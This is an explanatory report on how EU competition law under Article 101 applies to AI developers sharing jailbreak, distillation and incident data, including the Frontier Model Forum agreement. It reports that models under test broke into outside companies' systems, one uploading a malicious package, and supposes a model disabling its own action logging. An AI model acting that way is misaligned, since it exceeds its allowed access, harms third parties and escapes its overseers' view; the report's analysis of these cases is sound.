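# How Competing AI Developers Can Lawfully Share Incident and Threat Data

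## The competition-law question raised by shared AI safety data

Companies that develop large AI models compete for the same customers and defend themselves against many of the same attackers. Suppose a security team at one company finds a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse, and the team finds that the same wording works on a rival's model. The team would naturally want to warn the rival, but it is less clear what the warning may contain. It can probably include the wording itself, and perhaps the accounts that used it. It could also say how often the attack succeeded on the first company's own model, how long the fix will take, and whether a product launch will be delayed, but at some point these details turn a security warning into the kind of conversation between competitors that EU competition law can forbid. The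 penalties are large enough that a cautious lawyer may advise saying nothing.

Developers are already having such conversations. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working on safety with its main competitors, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for several weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive asked in the same month for an antitrust waiver (antitrust is the American term for competition law) so that developers could coordinate on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) is mainly about US law, but its point that fear of a competition case can deter cooperation, even when that fear has little legal basis, also applies elsewhere. The problem may therefore be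 partly the law itself and partly uncertainty about it.

### Threat data and incident data

Threat data is information about attacks on AI models or misuse of them. Examples include the wording of a jailbreak and a list of the accounts and network addresses behind an adversarial distillation campaign. In such a campaign, someone violates a provider's terms by querying its model on a large scale to train another model on the answers.

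Incident data is information about a failure, harm or near miss involving a developer's own AI system. In a recent case, the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It would be a near miss if a model switched off the logging of its actions in a pre-release test and an engineer happened to notice.

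The distinction matters because threat data mostly describes an outsider, while incident data describes the developer's own product. A rival that learns how a model failed may also learn how the model works or which release will be late. Felstead likewise lists the disclosure of incidents and near misses separately from the exchange of alignment methods, evaluation metrics and best practices. The distinction isn't always clear, though, because a single jailbreak can produce both kinds of data. Its wording is threat data, and the record of what the developer's model then did for the attacker is incident data.

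It also matters who receives the information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the European Commission's first use of its powers under the AI Act, when it demanded information from leading developers a few weeks after a series of cybersecurity incidents at several labs. Answering such a demand is not in itself a competition problem, because the Commission doesn't compete with the developers, but giving the same answer to a rival might be.

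### How Article 101 works

The relevant rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, with an exception in its third paragraph. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) are the main official explanation of how it applies to competitors. They are known as the Horizontal Guidelines because they deal with firms at the same level of a market. Chapter 6 covers information exchange. Paragraph numbers refer to the version published in the Official Journal on 21 July 2023 (C 259).

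Article 101 applies to "undertakings", which paragraph 10 defines as entities engaged in economic activity, whatever their legal status or financing. An unusual non-profit structure therefore does not exempt a developer. The article also applies to associations of undertakings, which could include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit through which member developers have agreed to share threat and safety information.

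There must also be some coordination between the firms. They have an agreement when they have expressed a shared will to cooperate. In a concerted practice, they have not reached an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In paragraph 14, the European Commission adds that a concerted practice requires later conduct on the market and a causal link between the firms' contact and that conduct.

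That requirement is a fairly low hurdle for an enforcer. Under paragraph 375, authorities can presume that firms which took part in the concerted practice and stayed active on the market took the information into account. To rebut the presumption, a firm has to act, for example by telling the sender that it does not want the information or by reporting the contact to the authorities, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains. HSF Kramer also notes that a single exchange can suffice, citing the *T-Mobile* case. If the jailbreak warning includes a confidential launch date, the rival that receives it is therefore at legal risk along with the sender, even if it never asked for the date.

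Coordination alone is not unlawful. It must restrict competition, either by object or by effect.

A restriction by object is conduct so harmful by its nature that an authority need not prove its effects. Under paragraph 413, an information exchange is a restriction by object if the information is commercially sensitive (roughly, something a firm would protect in a competitive market and that could influence its rivals' strategy) and the exchange could remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of changes in the firms' market conduct. The examples in paragraph 414 include future prices, production capacity and commercial strategy, as well as future product characteristics that matter to consumers.

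That last example comes from the 2021 *Car Emissions* decision, which shows that technical discussions are not exempt from competition law. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel, had used technical meetings to avoid competing on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Their discussions covered details such as the size of tanks for a cleaning fluid. A bare jailbreak warning is very different, because the carmakers went well beyond exchanging facts and reached an understanding about what each would build.

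A much closer comparison is a worked example at the end of chapter 6, in which social media platforms share the name, IP address and other identifying details of a seller of counterfeit goods. The European Commission concludes that, given its purpose, this exchange does not restrict competition by object, and that the information is unlikely to be commercially sensitive. It still advises the platforms to document the exchange and to limit any sensitive content to what they need to identify the counterfeiter. The parallel is good for attacker accounts but weaker for the jailbreak itself, because a working jailbreak, unlike a counterfeiter's address, reveals something about the quality of the product it affects.

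An exchange that does not restrict competition by object may still restrict it by effect. To establish this, an authority has to show actual or likely appreciable harm to competition in price, output, quality, variety or innovation (paragraph 30). It compares the market with what would have happened without the exchange. The risk is greater when the exchange is among a few large firms in a concentrated market than when it is among many small ones.

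If the exchange does restrict competition, whether by object or by effect, the firms can still rely on Article 101(3). Paragraph 36 sets out four conditions, and the exchange must meet all of them:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. The restriction is indispensable to achieving those gains.
3. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
4. The firms do not gain the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

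The firms carry the burden of proof (paragraph 35). "Consumers" here means the firms' customers and later purchasers. This definition is awkward for AI safety because a person harmed by a jailbreak may never have bought anything from either developer. An agreement that fails the test is automatically void.

### Fines, damages claims and American developers

Fines are a more serious consequence than the loss of a contract. Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law for competition cases, lets the Commission fine a company up to 10% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024) reports that the Commission adopted 225 enforcement decisions under the rules on restrictive agreements and abuse of dominance between May 2004 and August 2024, or about eleven a year. National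 competition authorities also bring cases under the same rules.

Developers that break competition law can face private claims as well as fines. Under the 2014 Damages Directive, anyone who suffered loss from an infringement can seek full compensation in a national court. Each participant is generally liable for the whole loss and must then recover the others' shares from them. A national court cannot contradict a Commission decision that found an infringement, so a fine can lead to years of litigation. In an AI case, the claimants might be business customers who paid too much or a smaller developer that the exchange shut out.

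Many of the largest developers are American, and the conversation about the jailbreak may well take place in California, but Article 101 can still apply. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the prohibition to producers based outside the Community because they had carried out their pricing agreement by selling inside it. In *Intel* (2017), a case about abuse of dominance, the court accepted that jurisdiction can also rest on conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. Article 101 also requires that the conduct be capable of affecting trade between member states, which is rarely in doubt for a model sold across the EU. Two US companies that both sell there should assume that the rule applies to what they tell each other about future products, wherever they say it.

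### Self-assessment and the Horizontal Guidelines

AI developers can no longer notify the Commission of an agreement and request an exemption, as firms could until Regulation 1/2003 ended that system in 2004. An agreement that restricts competition is now lawful only if it meets the conditions of Article 101(3). No prior decision is needed either way, so the firms have to assess this themselves. The procedure may change, as the Commission planned to propose a revision of the regulation in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). A new regulation could not remove the prohibition on anticompetitive agreements, which is in the Treaty.

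Article 101 does not apply where national law requires firms' conduct or leaves them no room to compete, but a public authority that merely urges competitors to cooperate gives them no immunity (paragraph 19). When firms exchange information and have some discretion over what they share, the European Commission holds them responsible for how they use that discretion (paragraph 372). An AI regulator that told developers to "share more" would therefore leave their legal position largely unchanged.

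The Horizontal Guidelines help firms with this self-assessment, but they are not legislation. They limit the Commission's discretion, because it cannot depart from its published rules without good reason. They do not bind the Court of Justice, which remains free to interpret the law differently (paragraph 49). They probably do not bind national authorities and courts either, since the Court held in *Expedia* (2012) that a similar Commission notice did not. A developer that follows the Guidelines closely is therefore better protected against a Commission fine than against a damages claim in, say, a German court. The Guidelines are also not a checklist that firms can apply mechanically (paragraph 4).

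They also contain no safe harbour for information exchange, meaning no set of conditions under which an exchange is automatically treated as lawful. By contrast, research and development agreements between competitors can benefit from an automatic exemption if the parties' combined market share is 25% or less, and for specialisation and joint production agreements the limit is 20%. The Commission explains the difference in a set of answers republished by a trade association, EuPC's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations* (2023). It says that even firms with small market shares can do significant harm by exchanging sensitive information, and that the exchange cannot be reversed afterwards.

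The nearest substitute is the Commission's separate notice on agreements of minor importance, under which cooperation between competitors with a combined share of no more than 10% generally does not restrict competition appreciably. The notice does not cover restrictions by object, and an exchange among the largest AI developers would probably exceed the threshold. The same answers from EuPC state that data sharing with a genuinely pro-competitive objective will in most circumstances not be a restriction by object, but the developers would still have to assess its effects.

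### Collusion and foreclosure

The European Commission has two main worries about information exchange. One is collusion. Competition depends on each firm deciding for itself what to do without knowing what its rivals will do, and exchanging sensitive information reduces that uncertainty. Paragraphs 377 to 380 describe several ways this can lead to collusion. A firm can signal what it would like its rivals to do, or how it would react to them. Firms can reach a common understanding without ever stating one. Firms that are already colluding can use the information to check whether anyone is cheating and to see when a newcomer is trying to enter the market.

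Sharing AI safety data is more likely to lead developers to coordinate on quality than on prices. If several developers regularly tell one another how much they spend on testing and how strictly their next models will refuse dangerous requests, each learns how little it can do on safety without falling behind the others. Paragraph 415 describes a similar case, in which manufacturers exchange information about products under development and agree not to sell anything greener than the law requires. The Commission would treat that as a restriction by object. AI companies compete partly on safety, so an exchange in the name of safety could in principle make their products less safe. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer sees competition in AI as a check on risk, while a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear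 more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

The other worry is foreclosure, or shutting out firms that do not take part. Under paragraph 382, this can happen when the shared information is strategically important, the exchange covers a significant share of the market, and competitors outside it cannot get access. For example, the five largest developers might warn one another about every new jailbreak within the hour, while a start-up outside the exchange learns of each one only when an attacker uses it. The start-up's model would then look less secure to business customers. Paragraph 383 extends the concern to related markets, where a firm that builds products on top of AI models might suffer in the same way.

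A remedy for one of the two harms can worsen the other. Admitting more firms reduces the risk of foreclosure but exposes sensitive information to more competitors. When firms share threat data, each new member also adds a security risk unrelated to competition law, because it could leak a working jailbreak.

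## What AI developers share about threats and incidents

Large AI developers warn one another mainly through a voluntary agreement among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other exchanges have started since early 2026, some connected to this agreement and some separate from it. Some of what the press calls safety cooperation involves no exchange of threat or incident data.

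### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information. When Anthropic published several jailbreak vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on attackers, the Forum briefed researchers at the other firms on the main lessons. These early briefings carried little risk because they drew on material the developers were publishing anyway. The Forum then spent a year with its members' experts and lawyers working out what else they could share, and on 28 March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information.

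| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Faults that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (crafted to make a model misbehave), data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from) |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Potential attackers, methods of attack, threat indicators |
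| Capabilities of concern | Abilities of a model that could cause large-scale harm to society | Abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, to offensive cyberattacks, and to model autonomy |

Most of this is threat data, except for information about capabilities of concern. A developer that tells the others how much its next model could help someone build a biological weapon is describing its own product, possibly before release, whether or not an attacker is involved.

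The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) lists nine permitted uses: threat detection, safe model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring for misuse, and checks on a member's own vulnerabilities. Most entries include a restriction such as "for safety and security purposes only".

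Some of these uses are hard to separate from ordinary product work. For example, a recipient may use the information to generate training data that closes known safety gaps in its own model. A model that refuses dangerous requests more reliably is also easier to sell, so a member can stay within the permitted uses and still change how it competes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 is the fullest account of what members have shared with one another, though it is short. The Forum reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" (presumably collections of working jailbreaks) and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could help a legitimate biologist or security researcher but also someone planning harm. The Forum gives no figures,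 so an outsider can't tell whether members exchange jailbreaks every day or a few times a year, or whether one member supplies most of them. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but it didn't describe any.

Even less is public about the safeguards. The overview in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public documents on the arrangement, but the agreement itself is not among them. The Forum says that its legal and technical infrastructure protects intellectual property and ensures antitrust compliance, but it does not explain how. It also doesn't say whether its staff check a submission before passing it on, whether recipients learn which member sent it, or what happens to a member that misuses it. It does say that the narrow scope brings together the teams who build technical solutions to the risks,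 which suggests engineers more than sales staff. That is somewhat reassuring, but engineers also decide what goes into the next product. Without more detail on the safeguards, nobody outside the Forum can properly assess the agreement under Article 101, or tell from the phrase "antitrust compliance" whether the lawyers considered EU law.

In February the Forum said it would pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. It also wants channels to governments and practices that fit with emerging incident-reporting rules.

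### Cooperation against distillation

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each publicly reported attempts to distil their models, all within two weeks of one another. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service.

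Sharing is useful because a campaign that spreads its queries over several providers may look like ordinary heavy use to each of them, and the pattern appears only when someone compares their records. It is less clear what the three firms exchanged. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* relays a proposed list of useful items from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank: account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, so a company could check whether it had received the same prompt as a rival without the rival revealing the wording.

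The best evidence on the limits of the cooperation is the sworn testimony that Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave to a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. Hendrix (2026) published a transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Meserole said that, because of antitrust concerns, the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all. He later said that current guidance left unclear what companies could do.

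Meserole admitted only in his oral answers that a conversation had never taken place. His prepared statement was milder. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

The testimony and the April report are compatible, since companies can detect a campaign together and still decide separately how to respond. The claim in Just Security that US companies "are not collaborating with each other to stop" distillation is true only if stopping it means more than detecting it.

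That line between identifying and countering makes some legal sense. To identify a campaign, companies exchange facts about accounts and traffic. To counter it, they might agree on whom to cut off, what limits to place on every customer, or how widely to release a new model. The Just Security article discusses limiting release. If several companies at first gave only trusted partners access to their strongest models, distillers would have to wait, but the plan fails if one comparable model is on open sale. The companies would therefore have to coordinate, which the article concedes could resemble an agreement to restrict output, and US law may condemn such an agreement without proof of its effects. Joint action against distillers also raises a problem that jailbreaks usually don't, because distillers are often AI companies themselves and the members would be acting together against competitors.

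A company can also counter distillation on its own, although it can act only on what it knows. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that Google had taken down a residential proxy network in January. Such networks hide the origin of traffic by routing it through home internet connections. She said more than 500 threat actors had been using this one, for purposes that included distillation.

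### The talks of September 2026

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at a briefing in Washington on 15 September 2026. He compared them to the way airlines help one another on safety. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) carries the original Bloomberg story.

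The other reports describe plans by the three developers to set common standards, not to exchange incident data as airlines do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes plans for a self-regulatory organisation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its reported name and its model, FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the discussions to before Amodei's essay, and its *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body might one day collect incident reports.

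Amodei's essay raised the separate possibility that developers might slow down together. This is a much riskier subject for competitors, and it drew a lawsuit almost at once. On 18 September, a private plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the United States over an alleged pact to slow development. *When AI safety starts to resemble an output agreement* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) covers the case, but the post lists ChatGPT-5.6 as its writer, so it is weak authority on the merits. It is clear enough, though, that the suit targets the alleged pact and not the exchange of security information.

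These subjects may be hard to keep apart in practice because the same few companies, and possibly the same people, are involved in all of them. A call about a new jailbreak could easily turn to release dates.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

The clearest recent examples of incident data come from a series of cases in 2026 in which models being tested got into third parties' computer systems.

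- OpenAI: one of its models hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during evaluations. Just Security called the case recent in an article written after 23 July.
- Anthropic: between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.
- Meta: it confirmed a case that CNN reported in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.
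- Google: it confirmed the cases behind *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, which The Indian Express published in September.

Anthropic explained its four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal anything.

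Even a short private report of the first case, shared early, could have been useful to a rival. The rival could have checked whether its own test environments were really sealed, and blocked outside connections in the network itself instead of relying on the model to stay inside the environment. A less obvious lesson is that telling a model it is in a simulation may give it a reason to treat real systems as legitimate targets. Perhaps most usefully, the rival could have searched the logs of its past tests for similar incidents.

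It is unclear whether any of this would have prevented a later case. The dates above are disclosure dates, and the tests at Meta and Google may already have taken place when Anthropic first disclosed its findings. It is also unclear whether the same kind of error was involved. Because Anthropic published its findings, its rivals got the main lesson anyway, and a private warning would mostly have given them more time and perhaps more technical detail.

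All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but it is unclear whether any of them used it to warn the others first. The agreement only partly covers such cases. A model's ability to break into a company's servers is a capability of concern, and the Forum's examples include offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. But a badly configured test environment is not a capability, and it isn't obviously a flaw in the model or an outside threat either. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum argues that voluntary sharing is generally the better channel for near misses and minor incidents that fall below the threshold for reporting to the authorities. If members want to share such incidents voluntarily, they may need to add a fourth category to the agreement.

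### Antitrust fear and other explanations

Developers and their allies often say they would share more if competition law were clearer. Meserole's testimony is the strongest support for this, because he spoke from direct knowledge and identified a particular conversation that had not happened. However, he works for the Forum, which AI developers fund. He noted in his written testimony that the Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he asked Congress for clarity, not an exemption, but the Forum's members want that clarity.

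An article in Just Security gives a plausible account of how fear of antitrust liability limits contact between researchers at rival companies. Antitrust analysis depends heavily on the facts, so a company's lawyers have to review each contact rather than give general permission, and busy researchers don't bother to ask. As evidence, the article cites off-the-record remarks by employees of leading developers, which nobody can check, and a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious legal teams would allow little contact between ordinary employees. The article also discloses that its authors developed an earlier legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the US bill it recommends.

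The article quotes a 2014 statement by the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, which is better evidence because the two agencies enforce antitrust law and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. They found that some companies hesitated to share cyber threat information with competitors because their advisers had warned them about antitrust. The finding is twelve years old and predates the AI developers' exchanges, but it concerned similar information.

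Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, in the same week that Amodei asked for one. Their companies were in the same talks but took opposite views of the law, and each had an interest in the position it took. OpenAI had just admitted to weeks of discussions with its rivals, so it was unlikely to add that it needed permission for them. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, which needs a waiver far more than sharing jailbreaks does. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

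Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many wanted official guidance. One expert who wanted neither an exemption nor guidance accepted that legal fears could discourage useful cooperation. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so their answers bear only indirectly on data sharing.

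The companies' actions are probably a better guide than their statements. Forum members have exchanged jailbreaks under existing law, and three of them reportedly later exchanged signs of distillation. They did not go on to discuss countermeasures, where a competition lawyer would expect serious legal risk to begin. That risk explains their restraint better than rivalry does, because all three companies have complained of distillation and would gain from ending it.

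The antitrust explanation is weaker for incident data. A developer whose model has broken into another company's servers can publish a factual account without consulting any rival, which carries little risk under competition law. If it delays or leaves out details, the more likely reasons are embarrassment, a possible legal claim from that company, and regulators' attention. It may also want to keep an unreleased model secret. The Frontier Model Forum lists regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability among the fears that discourage sharing, and warns that companies will hold back if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. Clearer competition rules would leave most of those fears in place.

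Nearly all of this evidence concerns American law and may not apply in Europe. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, but the European Commission's remain in force, so a developer's lawyers have more official guidance when they assess an exchange under Article 101. It is unknown whether this has made any developer more willing to share.

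## When threat and incident data is commercially sensitive

The legal risk of telling a rival about an attack or a failure depends first on whether the information is commercially sensitive. Paragraph 384 of the European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines defines this as information that a firm in a competitive market needs to protect to maintain or improve its competitive position. Exchanging such information is likely to influence rivals' strategy when it reduces uncertainty about how the market will operate.

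Whether the firms benefit from cooperating doesn't matter at this stage. Wrong information may still be commercially sensitive, because a rival that hears of a March launch may plan around it even if the launch was never going to happen then.

### What is usually sensitive and what is not

The European Commission generally treats information about prices as sensitive, even if exchanging it does not directly affect what end users pay. Paragraph 385 adds costs, capacity, production, quantities, market shares, customers, plans to enter or leave a market, and other important parts of a firm's strategy that the firm would have no reason to reveal to a competitor.

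An ordinary threat report can contain several kinds of commercially sensitive information. A report on a distillation campaign might mention how much computing capacity the campaign used, or what it cost the provider. Customer identities are the most awkward to share, because distillers often get access to a model by opening a paid account. A developer's list of accounts it suspects of distillation therefore identifies some of its customers. If some of the suspicions are wrong, the list includes legitimate businesses that a rival could try to win over.

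Paragraph 386 lists information that is generally not sensitive:

- the general functioning or state of an industry
- public policy and regulatory matters
- non-confidential technical issues relevant to the whole industry, such as standards or health and safety
- general, non-proprietary technology, such as whether a type of equipment is suitable for a task (but not one company's plans to adopt it)
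- general promotional opportunities (but not one company's promotional plans)
- non-strategic educational, technical or scientific data that benefits consumers
- non-strategic information that firms need in order to build new business partnerships

The entry on health and safety covers only non-confidential issues, so it excludes the most useful threat data, even though a jailbreak is a technical safety problem that often affects several models. Publishing a working jailbreak would give it to attackers. By the time a developer has fixed the flaw and can safely publish, the warning may be much less useful to its rivals.

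Threat data that doesn't fit the entry is not automatically sensitive. The list is not exhaustive, and developers usually keep jailbreaks secret because of attackers, not competitors. The entry on non-strategic technical data is a better fit because it doesn't require the data to be public, but it doesn't define "strategic", so developers have to look at the case law.

### Uncertainty about what rivals will do

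The Court of Justice allows a firm to adapt intelligently to its rivals' actual or expected conduct. But the firm may not reveal its intentions to them, or influence theirs, through contact whose object or effect is to create abnormal conditions of competition. This principle is the basis of the test for a restriction by object, which focuses on the timing, extent and details of rivals' next moves.

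The Court has applied this principle to information other than consumer prices. In *T-Mobile* (2009), Dutch mobile operators met and discussed cutting the payments they made to dealers for selling subscriptions. In *Dole* (2015), banana importers telephoned one another before setting their weekly quotation prices, which were not the prices buyers eventually paid. The Court held in both cases that a concerted practice can have an anticompetitive object without a direct link to consumer prices.

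*HSBC* (2023) concerned bank traders who manipulated Euribor, a benchmark interest rate, and discussed prices for derivatives linked to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on *Dole* and repeated that Article 101 protects the structure of the market and competition as such, as well as the immediate interests of competitors and consumers. AI developers therefore can't defend an exchange just by showing that nobody mentioned prices.

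All these cases involved information fairly close to a pricing decision. The 2024 judgment in *Banco BPN/BIC* matters more for AI developers because the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what makes information strategic. The Portuguese competition authority had fined 14 banks a total of €225 million, according to the Court's *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024). Every month between 2002 and 2013, the banks had told one another their current and planned credit spreads (roughly, the margin a bank adds to its own borrowing costs when it lends) and how much each had lent the previous month.

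The authority did not allege that the banks had also fixed prices or divided up customers. *The ECJ is Not Banking on Credit Institutions (Banco BPN Case)* (Guyon and Klein, 2024) describes the judgment as the first in which the Court ruled that such a standalone exchange can restrict competition by object. The Court left it to the Portuguese court to decide whether the banks' exchange did.

The Court of Justice of the European Union sets out a two-part test in its digest of the case. The information must be confidential, meaning that firms active on the market don't already know it. It must also be strategic, meaning that, when combined with what the recipients already know, it can reveal a participant's intentions on some parameter of competition. An authority need not show that the exchange could only have led the participants to follow the same course.

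Information about the past is also strategic if a recipient can infer from it, with sufficient precision, how a rival will act or would react to a strategic move. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Information Exchange with Competitors* explains that the banks' lending figures were not strategic in isolation because they related to the past, but the banks could combine them with the planned credit spreads. Before sharing even one harmless-looking number, a developer therefore has to consider what else its rivals know.

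Nearly all unpublished threat data is confidential in the Court's sense, so its legal treatment depends mainly on whether it is strategic. Mason Hayes & Curran point out that information shared shortly before it is made public may still be confidential. A developer that privately warns its rivals of an incident a week before announcing it should therefore check the warning as carefully as any other. The law firm also warns against sharing public information in a more complete or better organised form than the public can get. A joint file of published jailbreaks might be harmless, but it would need a closer look if each developer added its own failure rates.

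The judgment also gives developers some support, because the Court looks at the objective aims of an exchange. An exchange may restrict competition by object if its form and context leave only an anticompetitive explanation. A jailbreak warning obviously has another explanation, which is that the sender wants the recipient to block an attack. But that security purpose explains only the parts of the message that help to block the attack, so it wouldn't explain a statement that the sender's next model will cost less.

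Noerr's *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* (2025) argues that the judgment adds to legal uncertainty and therefore to the risk for firms. The criticism seems fair where rivals could combine the shared data with other information, since a sender can't know everything they have already learned. It is weaker for a message that contains only facts about an attacker, because rivals would have little to combine.

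### Technical discussions

In the *Car Emissions* case, the carmakers discussed how big to make the tank for AdBlue, the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and how far a car could travel on one tank. These were technical details, but they determined how often drivers would have to refill the tank and how thoroughly the car could clean its exhaust.

The case led to the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, and the Commission reduced the fines partly for that reason. It also told the carmakers that it had no competition concerns about some of their other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, quality standards for the fluid, and joint development of the software platform that controlled the dose.

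AI developers could draw a similar line. A common format for threat reports, like the filler neck, makes it easier to exchange information without settling how good anyone's model will be. Agreeing on how strictly the next model will refuse dangerous requests is more like agreeing on the size of the tank, because it would settle part of how good the models are.

In paragraph 415 of the Guidelines, the European Commission condemns an understanding not to sell greener products than the law requires, but it also describes a lawful exchange. Competitors worried about stricter environmental rules want to lobby together, so they exchange information about the environmental characteristics of their existing products. The Commission says this does not restrict competition as long as the information is historical and doesn't let the firms learn one another's intended market strategies.

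This suggests that developers have more freedom to discuss how a model on sale failed last year than how its successor will behave. But the condition that the information be historical could be hard to meet, because an incident report is usually most valuable when it is new, and a rival may be able to infer a lot about a developer's plans from a failure last week. How old the data must be depends on the market. Combining several firms' data can also make it less sensitive.

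### Benefits that cast doubt on the label

A developer accused of restricting competition by object would probably reply that the exchange made its own and its rivals' models safer. One issue in *HSBC* was whether an authority must consider such an argument when deciding if a restriction is by object. The General Court, the lower court, had held that HSBC must either show that the discussions were directly related and necessary to the functioning of the market or satisfy Article 101(3). The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) said in its press release that this was the wrong test and that, as a result, the General Court had not examined HSBC's arguments about benefits to competition.

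According to the judgment, those benefits count only if the firms demonstrate them, they are relevant and specifically related to the agreement, and they are significant enough to justify a reasonable doubt about whether the agreement was sufficiently harmful to competition. Paragraph 419 of the Guidelines applies the same conditions to information exchange.

The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted HSBC's argument about the test but found that HSBC had not met it. HSBC's traders had discussed "mids", the midpoints between the prices at which a bank offers to buy and to sell. HSBC argued that a trader who is more certain of the midpoint takes less risk and can offer customers a better price. The Court held that this would not create a reasonable doubt even if it were true. Managing risk and uncertainty was one of the main ways the banks competed, and the traders had reduced that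 uncertainty for themselves to the disadvantage of everyone else on the market.

Developers that exchange jailbreaks have a much better argument, because the benefit comes from blocking attackers, not from knowing more about one another. They would still have to demonstrate that benefit. The Frontier Model Forum has said publicly that sharing led to concrete improvements, but it didn't describe any, so its statement would be weak evidence. A better record would show when a warning arrived, whether the recipient's model was vulnerable, and how many attempts the recipient blocked after the fix. The benefit must also come from the information in dispute. If a developer sends a jailbreak and a launch date in the same email, the benefit of sharing the jailbreak doesn't help justify sharing the date.

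If an argument of this kind succeeds, the authority must prove harmful effects instead of presuming them, but the exchange may still be unlawful. The Court has long refused to weigh benefits against harms when deciding whether a restriction exists, because that weighing belongs under Article 101(3).

### When the effects decide the case

To assess an exchange's effects on competition, the European Commission looks at the information, the way firms exchange it, and the market. There is no fixed threshold for market share, but the participants must cover enough of the market that outsiders couldn't undercut any collusion. In *Insurance Ireland* (2022), they accounted for 98% of it. An exchange among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum might cover a large share of the market for the most capable models, depending on how an authority defined that market and counted Chinese and open-weight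 competitors.

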